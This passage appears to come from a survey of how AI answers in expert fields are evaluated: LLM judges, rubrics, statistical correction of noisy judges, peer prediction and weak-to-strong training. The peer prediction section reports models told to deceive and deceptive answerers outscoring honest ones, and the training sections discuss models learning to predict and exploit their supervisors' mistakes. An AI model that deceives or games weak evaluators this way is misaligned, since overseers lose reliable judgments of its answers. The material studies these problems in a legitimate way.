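The study has no expert marks, so it can't show which scores were right, but the tutoring pitch is a real example of the shared blind spots that voting can't correct.

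### Marking against a reference answer

A judge with a reference answer only has to decide whether a statement matches the reference, not whether it is true. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) collects 876 questions about South Korean fire-safety law, along with the National Fire Agency's official replies.

One person asked whether the floor area of a storey with an open-air corridor should be measured only to the inner walls. The area helps determine whether the law treats the storey as "windowless", in which case it needs extra equipment such as sprinklers. The agency replied that the calculation must follow the Building Act, which measures to the centre lines of walls and columns. Someone without the reply would need to know that the fire rules take their definition of floor area from another law, but anyone who has read it can see that an answer recommending the inner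 walls is wrong.

Two of the researchers, who work in data science, marked GPT-4o's answers in this way, using the official replies and the relevant legal texts. They report that the task needed no specialist legal expertise. Their kappa, which measures how well they agreed with each other, was 0.88, but two non-lawyers can misread a rule in the same way. No lawyer marked the same answers, so nobody knows how often the two were right.

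GPT-4o also served as the judge. It saw the question, the official reply and the answer, but not the legal texts.

| | Researchers: correct | Researchers: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge accepted 85% of the answers that the researchers accepted and 3% of those they rejected, which gives a Youden's J of 0.82. Claude Opus 5.5's error rates on the solar-cell questions give a J of 0.58, but the tasks and the ground truth were different.

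Most of the judge's errors were false rejections. Many occurred when the official reply was brief and the judge treated the answer's extra detail as a departure from it. The judge also sometimes accepted a vague answer that omitted a body it should have named, such as the Ministry of National Defense.

### What a reference leaves out

In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026), an LLM judge agreed with medical experts less than the experts agreed with each other. The researchers turned multiple-choice questions into open ones and had models answer them. Six experts and the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then decided whether each answer was correct, using the official answer as a reference. The experts' kappa with each other on a shared set of control items was 0.92 after the researchers removed one outlier. The judge's kappa with the experts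 was 0.65.

The experts accepted 220 of 743 answers and the judge accepted 270. These totals and the kappa imply that the judge accepted about 83 answers that the experts rejected and rejected about 33 that the experts accepted, which gives a J of roughly 0.69. The judge was too lenient here but too strict in the fire-safety study.

A senior physician reviewed 74 of the disagreements. Some answers contained an error in unrequested material. Others misused real medical terms or used terms that don't exist. Others answered a reasonable reading of the question that the reference answer didn't cover. The experts looked for clinically relevant errors, while the judge relied more on overlap with the reference answer.

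Suppose the reference answer is "nitrofurantoin" and a model writes "nitrofurantoin, which is also safe in severe kidney failure". The answer matches the reference, but the added claim is dangerous. An outsider comparing the two texts might notice the addition but couldn't tell from the reference that it was false.

References can also be wrong or out of date. Experts in the Polish study discarded the question as invalid in 167 of 1,200 judgments, mostly because it was poor or outdated. An evaluator without domain knowledge would probably have graded the answers anyway. In South Korea, a 2022 reform split the fire-safety code in two, and Chae and colleagues note that search engines often still rank the old version first. A reference taken from that version could cause a judge to reject an answer that follows the current law.

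A good reference can still make up for a weak judge. Krumdick and colleagues found that a small model with high-quality references agreed with experts more than a much stronger model with model-written references. This is encouraging for anyone testing models on a fixed set of questions. It is less useful when a doctor asks a model about a new patient, because the doctor wouldn't need the model's answer if a specialist had already written the correct one.

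### A judge that passed every candidate

An AI judge can mark badly even when it has the correct solution. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. Each model wrote a ruling on a case, and both the official committee and GPT-4o marked the rulings out of 100, with 50 needed to pass. GPT-4o had eight marking criteria and a correct solution set out in twelve points.

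| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total from the committee | 37 | 30 | 8 |
| Total from GPT-4o | 88 | 90 | 85 |
| Committee's mark for legal provisions (of 30) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o's mark for legal provisions (of 30) | 28 | 28 | 28 |

GPT-4o's marks would have been enough for all three models to pass. It gave Bielik, a small Polish model whose ruling the committee found incomprehensible, nearly the same marks as the other two.

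GPT-4o identified a difference between Bielik's ruling and the correct solution but gave it far too little weight. According to the correct solution, the public body should have asked the bidder for its missing documents under Article 107(2) of the procurement law. Bielik's ruling relied on Article 107(3), which restricts such requests. GPT-4o called this a "minor discrepancy" and deducted two points, while the committee thought Bielik had misidentified the central legal issue.

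The test used one AI judge, a 2024 model, on three rulings. The committee knew that AI had written the rulings, which may have made it harsher, although its members denied this. Such a bias would have to be very large to explain gaps of 51 to 77 points.

### Turning a judgment into yes-or-no questions

Part of the trouble may lie in the criteria. The one for legal provisions offered up to 30 points for choosing, interpreting and applying the law correctly. It names a quality without describing what a ruling with that quality would contain, so the judge still has to supply the legal knowledge. The twelve-point solution is more specific, and a lawyer could turn much of it into questions like these:

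- Does the ruling find that the appeal was on time, because the deadline fell on a Saturday and moved to Monday 5 May?
- Does it give the correct fee as 15,000 zloty, instead of the 20,000 that the bidder paid?
- Does it decide in the bidder's favour?
- Does it say that the public body should have asked for the missing documents under Article 107(2)?
- Does it order the public body to pay costs of 18,760 zloty?

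Most people could answer these questions without legal training. The lawyer would also have to set the weights, perhaps by making the fourth question worth half the marks. The judge would then only have to match statements and add up points, and could not dismiss the wrong article as a minor discrepancy. Karp and colleagues did not test such a list.

Such a list can also include faults. An outsider can check that every article cited in a ruling exists, and the committee did find citations of nonexistent provisions. But the committee also faulted GPT-4.1 for inventing a legal problem that wasn't in the case. A lawyer can't list in advance every problem that a candidate might invent. She could add the question "Does the ruling address only problems that arise in the case?", but answering it would take a lawyer.

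### One rubric or many small checks

If a rubric already exists, the judge can apply it all at once or one piece at a time. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five methods:

1. **Single rubric.** The judge gets the whole rubric in one prompt.
2. **Metaprompting.** A model first rewrites the rubric to make it more detailed and structured.
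3. **List of items.** The judge decides separately whether the answer contains each required point, and the points are added up.
4. **Criteria decomposition.** A model splits the rubric into criteria and subcriteria. Software then sets their weights to fit artificial examples.
5. **Prompt optimization.** Software searches for the wording that gives the smallest errors on artificial examples.

The researchers used four kinds of work that experts had already marked: school essays, AI responses to harmful requests, answers to specialist biology questions, and attempts by AI agents to order DNA. They measured the average distance between the judge's mark and the experts' mark as a percentage of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, a mark one point off is a 10% error.

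The table shows results for a large judge, GPT-4.1, and a smaller one, Claude 3.5 Haiku. "Split" means criteria decomposition for the first two tasks and the list of items for the others, because the researchers used only one of these methods on each task.

| Task | Judge | Single rubric | Split | Rubric rewritten by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | GPT-4.1 | 13.4% | 13.6% | 13.1% |
| Essays | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6% | 18.0% | 13.7% |
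| Harmful requests | GPT-4.1 | 9.8% | 23.5% | 43.6% |
| Harmful requests | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.3% | 38.7% | 43.7% |
| Biology | GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% | 12.9% |
| Biology | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% | 25.8% |
| Ordering DNA | GPT-4.1 | 3.8% | 8.6% | 13.3% |
| Ordering DNA | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6.0% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

The single rubric did best overall. On the biology questions, all three smaller judges were more accurate with a split rubric and both larger ones were less accurate, although most of these differences were within the margin of error. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble applying many criteria at once. Hu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they split texts into claims.

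The poor results for criteria decomposition are weaker evidence about splitting criteria in general, because a model chose the subcriteria and the weights came from 85 artificial examples that may not have resembled the real work. The biology lists are a better test of the yes-or-no approach, because specialists had written up to 22 required points for each question.

In the biology task, three research assistants who had taken at most an introductory college biology course used a specialist's rubric to mark 48 answers without looking anything up. Their average error was 18.7%, compared with 12.0% for GPT-4.1. Adjusting for differences between individual graders shrank the gap to 1.5 percentage points, and it was no longer statistically significant. Nobody marked the answers without the rubric, so the experiment can't show how much of the assistants' accuracy came from it.

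### Who writes the rubric

Specialists would be needed much less if a model could write the rubric, but the results so far are discouraging. In the RAND study, a model rewrote an expert's rubric, and the new version usually made little difference or made the judging worse. On responses to harmful requests, it more than tripled the error of both judges in the table. In the study by Song and colleagues, judges that wrote their rubrics independently had a correlation of only about 0.24.

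A more basic limit is that a model-written rubric can't add a requirement outside the model's knowledge. It can still prompt a judge to use knowledge the judge already has, as happened when Claude cited the tutoring ban.

The alternative is to collect the knowledge from specialists systematically. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe how the company Forum AI does this:

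1. Senior specialists evaluate the same AI outputs and explain their reasoning in interviews.
2. A small team turns the recurring patterns into written standards with rating scales, and revises them until other specialists can apply them consistently.
3. A largely separate group of specialists uses the standards to label a set of examples. A senior specialist settles most disagreements, and a larger group votes on the hardest.
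4. Engineers adjust an LLM judge until it reproduces those labels about as well as the specialists agree with one another, or until it stops improving.

The company tried this on AI answers about the news. On neutrality, two experts applying the standards agreed at 0.72 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. The judge's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.86 against the experts' consensus. On two measures of source quality, the experts' agreement was 0.83 and 0.69, and the judge's F1 was 0.81 and 0.97. F1 can be high simply because a label is common. If 90% of items deserve a label, a judge that always gives it will have an F1 of 0.95.

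Goldfarb and colleagues also report that this judge did much better on source quality than leading models without the specialists' input. They argue that the specialists' reasoning made the difference. That is plausible, but the judge had also been repeatedly adjusted against the specialists' labels, which could account for part of the gain. The company also has an interest in the result, since it builds evaluations of this kind.

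### Whether a rubric removes the need for domain knowledge

A good rubric reduces the knowledge a marker needs, as it seems to have done for the research assistants and the lay raters of emotional support. This may be enough if the aim is to save specialists' time.

But a specialist still has to supply the knowledge, and the more of it she writes into a rubric, the fewer cases the rubric fits. The twelve points from the Polish exam contain nearly all the law that a marker needs, but they are useless for any other case. The general criterion about legal provisions applies to every case, but a marker has to know the law to use it. Forum AI's standards for news sources fall between the two, because a judgment about what makes a source reliable carries over from one answer to the next. Medical advice is harder to cover this way. A rubric for bladder infections can list the usual dangers, but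 an unusual patient may need a separate rubric, and writing it would take about as much expertise as treating the patient.

The marker also needs some knowledge of the field to recognize a listed point in whatever terms the answer uses. An outsider may not realize that "avoid if her eGFR is below 45" is about kidney function. An LLM judge has an advantage here because it can probably interpret the vocabulary, even when it can't be trusted to judge the treatment.

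A rubric also covers only what its author knew. If an answer recommends a newer and better treatment that isn't in the rubric, the outsider will mark it down, and so may an LLM judge that follows the rubric closely. Similarly, some of the medical exam answers took a valid reading of the question that the official answer didn't cover. This limit matters little while specialists know more than the models they are marking. If a model comes to know more than the specialist who wrote the rubric, some of its best answers will lose marks because they go beyond what the rubric covers.

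## Estimating quality statistically from unreliable judges

A developer choosing between two models needs to know how often each is right, which is easier to find out than whether a particular answer is right. The developer can estimate this rate even from a judge who makes many mistakes, if it is known how often she makes them. Researchers have also proposed ways to estimate quality when specialists can only rule out options in their own fields, or when nobody grades the answers at all.

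### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and accepts 70% of a model's answers overall. Rearranging the earlier formula for the share that a judge reports as right gives

share right = (share accepted − false acceptance rate) ÷ (recall − false acceptance rate)

= (0.70 − 0.40) ÷ (0.90 − 0.40) = 60%.

The estimate from the raw verdicts was therefore ten points too high. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes using it for LLM judges.

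The correction fixes the average but doesn't improve any single verdict. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 54 of the 60 right ones and 16 of the 40 wrong ones. So 23% of the accepted answers are wrong, and the calculation doesn't show which ones. The average may be enough to choose between two models, but the doctor who asked about nitrofurantoin needs to know whether her particular answer is right.

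### When the error rates are uncertain

Evaluators seldom know a judge's error rates exactly. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, work out what follows from minimum standards alone. If a judge accepts at least a share *a* of right answers and rejects at least a share *b* of wrong ones, and accepts a share *y* overall, then the share of right answers lies between

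(*y* + *b* − 1) ÷ *b* and *y* ÷ *a*,

within the limits of 0 and 1. The table applies this and the earlier correction to a judge who accepts 70% of a large set of answers.

| Right answers the judge accepts | Wrong answers the judge accepts | Possible share of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40% | 60% |
| 88% to 92% | 35% to 45% | 53% to 66% |
| 85% to 95% | 30% to 50% | 44% to 73% |
| At least 90% | At most 40% | 50% to 78% |
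| At least as large a share as of wrong answers | Unknown | 0% to 100% |

Adding more judges doesn't narrow the range in the last row. Chen and colleagues prove that, without outside evidence of how the judges' votes differ between right and wrong answers, any pattern of agreement is compatible with any share of right answers from 0% to 100%. Three judges might all accept the same 70% of answers because those answers are right, or because they are fluent. Dawid and Skene's method (1979) infers raters' error rates from their agreement, but it typically assumes that raters err independently, which AI judges are unlikely to do.

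The outside evidence usually comes from experts who mark a small sample. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses such a sample to bound the judge's error rates. Suppose experts mark 50 answers, and the judge accepts 27 of the 30 right ones and 8 of the 20 wrong ones. The method would then restrict its estimate of the judge's recall to between about 81% and 94%, and of its false acceptance rate to between about 29% and 53%. Within those bounds, it looks for the combination of model quality and error rates that best fits both the experts' marks and the judge's verdicts on a much larger set of answers.

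On collections of toxic comments and unsafe responses, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with rival methods. Grouping the items by the judge's confidence and estimating separate error rates for each group reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest with few human labels. If the bounds exclude the true rates, the estimate will be biased, and more verdicts from the judge won't remove that bias.

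The mathematics also limits how much expert work a judge can replace. If the experts' sample is the only source of information about the error rates, then Shen and colleagues' large-sample formula implies that extra verdicts can cut the variance of the estimate by at most

J² × *x*(1 − *x*) ÷ [*y*(1 − *y*)],

where *x* is the share of right answers. For the judge in the example, this is 0.25 × 0.24 ÷ 0.21, or 29%. Fifty expert marks plus unlimited verdicts from this judge are therefore worth about as much as 70 expert marks. Bounds can improve on this somewhat if they are accurate. To save much more expert time, a developer has to reuse error rates measured on other material.

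### When the error rates change

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that such reuse can go badly wrong. It compared two small models on biology questions with known answers, and Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives Gemma 3's estimated lead in percentage points.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
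|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Correction with separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Both judges favoured the worse model, and correcting their scores with shared error rates increased the error. The judges could hardly tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones (J was 0.09 and 0.18), but did better with Qwen 2.5 (0.38 and 0.53). Because the correction divides by J, a mismatch in the error rates distorts the result more when J is small. Using separate error rates for each model avoided a confident error, but with Mistral Large as the judge, the 95% interval ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was better.

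PPI++ starts from experts' marks on a sample of each model's answers and gives the judge's verdicts less weight the less informative they are. It correctly identified the better model but overstated that model's lead. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and treating every estimate with caution when J is low.

Harder questions can cause the same problem with a single model. Suppose the judge from the first example accepts 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones on harder questions. If the model is right half the time, the judge will again accept 70% of its answers. Using the old error rates will again give an estimated accuracy of 60%, which is now ten points too high, and the error can't be detected from the acceptance rate. This is a serious risk in expert fields because, as Krumdick and colleagues found, AI judges are less reliable on questions they can't answer themselves.

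### Specialists who can only rule options out

A medical question may span so many fields that no single doctor can answer it, though a cardiologist may be sure that the problem isn't the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such rejections to estimate accuracy. Each question has *K* options, each in a different specialist's field.

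1. For each question, the evaluator picks one of the *K* specialists at random.
2. The specialist says whether the right answer is the option in her field.
3. A "yes" gives the right answer. A "no" gives a *complementary label*, an option known to be wrong.
4. Among the questions with a complementary label, the evaluator counts how often the model chose the option that the specialist ruled out.

When the model is wrong, it has chosen one of *K* − 1 wrong options. A wrong option picked at random will match that choice once in *K* − 1 times, so

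accuracy = 1 − (*K* − 1) × the rate at which the model chooses the ruled-out option.

If specialists rule out 10% of a model's answers to four-option questions, the model's estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70%. This is an average, and it doesn't identify all the wrong answers. Of the 30% that are wrong, specialists have ruled out only a third. The other 20% are among the 90% not ruled out, so an answer that hasn't been ruled out still has a 22% chance of being wrong (0.2 ÷ 0.9).

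A rejection carries less information than a right answer, so the method needs 1 + (*K* − 2) ÷ accuracy times as many labels to match the precision of ordinary labels. The multiplier is about 4 in this example, but 71 for a model that is right 20% of the time on questions with 16 options.

Yin and colleagues tested the arithmetic by generating complementary labels from answer keys. On medical licensing questions, estimates from 300 such labels per run averaged 92.7%, the same as the model's accuracy on the full set. On a small set of Japanese financial reports with 16 industries to choose from, the estimate was 10.8%, compared with 19.4% from ordinary labels. Combining the two kinds of label gave steadier results. No specialists took part, so the tests don't show how often they would wrongly reject an option.

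The formula fails if the ruled-out options aren't random. Suppose specialists comment only on options that are obviously wrong, and a model that is right 70% of the time chooses one of them only 3% of the time. The formula would put its accuracy at 91%. An outsider who ruled out whatever she could dismiss with a quick search would probably introduce the same bias. Mistaken rejections instead lower the estimate, by three points with four options for each percentage point of right answers that specialists wrongly rule out. Yin and colleagues also name biased experts and overlapping fields as difficulties. The method works only for questions with a fixed list of options.

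### Scoring answers by what they predict

*Peer prediction* needs no marks from specialists. It starts from the idea that someone who understands a question can often foresee other people's mistakes. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to language models. The paper's slides introduce the method with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The right answer is 4, because travelling around the circle adds a turn to the obvious answer of 3, the ratio of the radii. The setters of a 1982 American college entrance test that included this question got it wrong.

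Suppose Alice answers 4 and predicts that Bob will say 3, while Bob answers 3 and predicts that Alice will also say 3. Only Alice predicted the other's answer correctly, so an evaluator who can't do the geometry can guess that she knows more.

This simple version depends on Alice and Bob being honest. As Qiu and colleagues point out in the slides, nothing stops them from lying. The full method asks them only for their answers and leaves the predicting to a separate language model:

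1. The predictor estimates the probability of Bob's answer without seeing Alice's.
2. It reads Alice's answer and estimates the probability again.
3. Alice receives log P(Bob's answer given Alice's answer) − log P(Bob's answer).
4. The procedure repeats for all pairs of answerers, and each answerer's score is the average.

If Alice's answer raises the probability that the predictor assigns to Bob's answer from 20% to 40%, she gets log₂(0.4 ÷ 0.2) = 1 point. If her answer makes the prediction worse, lowering the probability to 10%, she loses 1 point. If the probability stays at 20%, she gets 0.

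The main theorem assumes that all answerers and predictors share the same prior beliefs about which answers tend to occur together. Under that assumption, nobody can raise their expected score by lying if everyone else is honest, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. This is roughly because distorting an answer can't add information to it. A second theorem allows prior beliefs to differ, and shows that honesty is still close to the best strategy if there are many answerers and predictors from the same population.

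Neither theorem guarantees that the better of two answers gets the higher score. By Bayes' rule, Alice's answer raises the probability of Bob's by the same factor as Bob's raises the probability of Alice's, so with an ideal predictor both would get the same score from that pair. Any ranking of the two has to come from comparisons with other answerers or from imperfections in real predictors.

### Weak predictors and strong models

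Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on 37,079 questions from 85 subjects, using models with between 135 million and 405 billion parameters, a rough measure of size. In one test, two copies of the same model answered each question, one told to be honest and the other to deceive. When the copies had 7 billion parameters, peer prediction with a 360-million-parameter predictor scored the honest copy higher on 78.5% of questions (chance is 50%). LLM judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the difference in size was more than a hundredfold.

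The researchers suggest that a weak predictor does well because it can't work out the answer itself and has to rely on what it reads, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and loses more points. The pattern was uneven, however. With the same 7-billion-parameter answerers, a 3-billion-parameter predictor favoured the honest copy on only 44.3% of questions.

Deception is also easier to detect than honest mistakes. The next table shows how well each method's scores correlated with whether individual answers were right, for answering models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

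| Size of the predictor or judge | Peer prediction | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues attribute the low figures to comparing a graded score with a yes-or-no label. That explains only part of the shortfall, because if half the answers were right, a bell-shaped score that perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would still have a correlation of about 0.8 with the label. Peer prediction was better at estimating averages. The correlation between a model's mean score and its accuracy was 0.50 overall and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

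Shared errors are the method's main weakness. If every answerer sincerely believed that the circle turned three times, their answers would predict one another well and the method would not detect the mistake. Deceptive answerers can benefit in the same way. With four answerers and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, the deceptive ones outscored the honest ones when there were at least two of them. A much smaller predictor was less vulnerable, though its results were mixed when three answerers were deceptive.

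According to the slides, someone who knows something nobody else knows also has no incentive to report it, because it won't help predict anyone's answer. A model that had surpassed all the others would be in that position. Qiu and colleagues propose a large, diverse group as a remedy, but call this a heuristic.

### Consistent judges that may be wrong

A judge's consistency does not show that its scores are reliable, even when experts are too scarce to check them. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small models score the same responses three times with the same rubric. One gave identical scores 97.3% of the time and the other 92.3%, but their scores had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the average scores from nine people.

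In October 2026, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*) faced the same problem with an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Five AI judges scored 1,200 of the coach's responses on seven qualities, such as correctness and safety. Claude had written the reference answers, and no dental hygiene expert had checked them or scored the responses.

Some of the judges' consistency was uninformative. When the judges running on local computers failed to return a score, they failed the same way when rerun. One judge gave every response in two of the six sets full marks for relevance, so those scores were consistent but could not distinguish more relevant responses from less relevant ones.

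Agreement between judges was harder to interpret. On six of the seven qualities, the rankings from one local judge, Qwen3.8-27B, matched those from two commercial models about as closely as the two commercial models' rankings matched each other. But the average correctness score for one version of the coach ranged from 0.73 to 0.95 depending on the judge. At most one of those averages can be exactly right, and a judge could match the commercial models by making the same mistakes.

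Other studies have measured how much such mistakes overlap. A standard formula for the number of independent judges that a panel is worth is

number of judges ÷ [1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors].

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39)). All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%); if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that using different model families, prompts or training seeds did not eliminate the shared errors.

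A judge that disagrees with all the others may therefore be right. In the dental study, GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 121 of 400 responses for invented claims, including 39 that none of the other four judges flagged. DeShong and colleagues say they cannot tell without experts whether these 39 flags were real errors that the others missed or false alarms, and they plan to include these cases in an expert review.

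## Training a stronger model on a weaker evaluator's judgments

When developers train a model on a weak evaluator's verdicts, the model can learn the evaluator's mistakes. How much harm this does depends on the kind of training. In *imitation*, the evaluator labels a set of examples and a stronger model learns to reproduce the labels. The labels are fixed, so at worst the model copies the mistakes in them. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward when the evaluator approves. It becomes more likely to write whatever wins approval, including the kinds of wrong answers the evaluator misses.

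### Learning from a weaker teacher's labels

A model that perfectly reproduced the labels of an evaluator who is wrong 40% of the time would also be wrong 40% of the time. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found that stronger models usually do better than this. They worked at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family, and let small models stand in for people who will one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. For each task they did the following:

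1. They trained a small model, the teacher, on correct labels.
2. The teacher labelled new examples, making its usual mistakes.
3. They trained a larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
4. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the *ceiling*, an estimate of what the student could do with perfect supervision.

The *performance gap recovered* is

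(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered (72 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.6 of the gap. A value of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as it would have with correct labels. Any value above 0 counts as *weak-to-strong generalization*.

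The researchers used 22 sets of yes-or-no questions on subjects such as ethics and common sense, as well as chess puzzles. They also used *reward modelling*, which here meant predicting which of two ChatGPT responses a person would prefer.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain training on the teacher's labels | Gap recovered with extra methods |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80% with the weakest teacher and the largest student |
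| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the weakest teachers, sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Higher, after passing the labels through a chain of intermediate models |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | 30% to 40%, but only by using correct labels to decide when to stop training |

Reward modelling matters most in practice, because developers use reward models to train assistants, and it is where students gained least.

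A student can also beat its teacher without benefiting from the training. On the chess puzzles, some students with very weak teachers did worse than the same model with no puzzle training. The "performance gap recovered" metric doesn't include that comparison.

### How a student can outdo its teacher

A large model learns much from its general training before it sees any labels. Burns and colleagues argue that the labels therefore only have to indicate which part of that knowledge to use, rather than teach the model the task, and labels with many mistakes can still do that.

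Labelling mistakes do the least harm when the student model can't find a pattern in them. Suppose non-specialists label 1,000 medical answers that all omit a necessary kidney test. If each labeller makes a random mistake 30% of the time, they will correctly reject about 700 of the answers, and a student that treats similar answers alike will learn to reject all of them. If the labellers don't know the test is necessary, they will accept all 1,000, and collecting more labels from them will only reinforce the error.

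Burns and colleagues used two sets of equally accurate labels to test whether the kind of error affects how much a student improves on its teacher. In the first set, they flipped correct labels at random, and the student became far more accurate than the labels. In the second, they built the teacher from a subset of the student's own features, so the student could reproduce every label, and it hardly improved on its teacher.

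In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did, although the researchers had trained them all to imitate. To discourage copying further, they changed the *loss*, the quantity that training tries to minimize, to

(1 − *α*) × mismatch with the teacher's label + *α* × mismatch with the student's own answer.

This *confidence loss* reinforces the student's own predictions. Their weight, *α*, rises to 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose the teacher gives an answer a 40% chance of being right and the student gives it 80%, which the method rounds up to 100%. Training then moves the student's estimate towards 0.25 × 40% + 0.75 × 100% = 85%, whereas plain training would move it down towards 40%.

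This change raised the median gap recovered on the language questions from about 25% to nearly 80% when the weakest teacher was paired with the largest student. It did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students, probably because their own predictions were not much better than the teacher's. The method also rounds exactly half of each batch up and half down, which relies on knowing that half of the proposed answers are right. A developer may not know what share of answers are right in a specialist field.

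### Labels that are wrong in a pattern

Evaluators without domain knowledge tend to make systematic mistakes, such as trusting answers that are long or full of references. A student model that can easily predict its teacher's verdicts may learn only to predict them. Burns and colleagues worried that future models, trained on huge amounts of human writing, will be very good at predicting human mistakes. To simulate this, they added the teacher's verdict to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% with plain training, and from about 80% to 5% with the confidence loss.

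The researchers also warned that their tasks may have been too easy. The models had probably read people's correct answers to similar questions, which made the knowledge easier to draw out than knowledge no one has written down may be. An experiment with images partly addresses this. The teacher was an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, and the student had never seen a labelled image before training on the teacher's labels. The student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, recovering 42% of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the ceiling. The researchers' plan for applying the method to future systems also assumes that a model has no hidden aims after its general training.

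Later theory confirms that systematic mistakes in the weak labels limit what the student can learn. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, within its framework, that plain training on weak labels is not *consistent*, meaning that the student's estimates don't converge on the truth even with unlimited data. The mistakes may also cluster in one group of cases. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) gives the example of medical labels biased towards certain patient groups. A student trained on those labels could have a good average score and still perform poorly on patients outside those groups.

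One remedy is to train only on the labels most likely to be correct. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of labels in which the teacher was most confident. This helped when the teacher's accuracy was about 60%, but no longer helped once it reached 70% to 80%. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes learning when to trust the teacher. It notes that confidently wrong labels can make training fail under *distribution shift*, when the new questions differ from those the teacher learned on.

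Another approach is to use several teachers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), the student learns during training how much weight to give each teacher. It usually gave the most weight to the best teacher without being told which one that was. This would help least when all the teachers make the same mistake, as a group of non-specialists might.

An evaluator could also label only the cases she finds easy and leave the student to work out the rest. Burns and colleagues tested this by training students on easy chess puzzles with correct labels. The students improved on average, but on hard puzzles they did no better than the same models without puzzle training, and sometimes slightly worse. Results were more encouraging on language questions, where large models trained on easy examples often performed well.

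### Why the most accurate teacher may not be the best

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, explain mathematically why a teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to how well its student will do. They divide a teacher's error into a part that the student is able to reproduce and a part that it filters out. For a simple kind of student, with error measured as a mean square,

student's error = error it would have with correct labels + reproducible part of the teacher's error.

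Take a student whose error would be 1 with correct labels, and two possible teachers:

| Teacher | Teacher's error | Part the student can reproduce | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Teacher B is more accurate than teacher A, but B's student ends up worse than B, while A's student ends up better than either teacher. Li and Cai prove that choosing or weighting teachers by the teachers' own errors can be arbitrarily worse than the best choice, relative to the error the student could have avoided.

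Their results hold for students that respond linearly to labels, so they don't cover ordinary training of a whole language model. But the pattern matches the experiments by Burns and colleagues, in which equally accurate labels produced very different students. A non-specialist who makes frequent but haphazard mistakes may be a better teacher than one who makes fewer mistakes but always accepts an answer that sounds authoritative.

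### Judges trained on weaker models' answers

Even a judge trained on correct verdicts can become less reliable when the answers come from a stronger model. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges to pick the right answer from a pair written by the same model. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the weaker models solved 17% to 26% and the stronger ones 42% to 50%.

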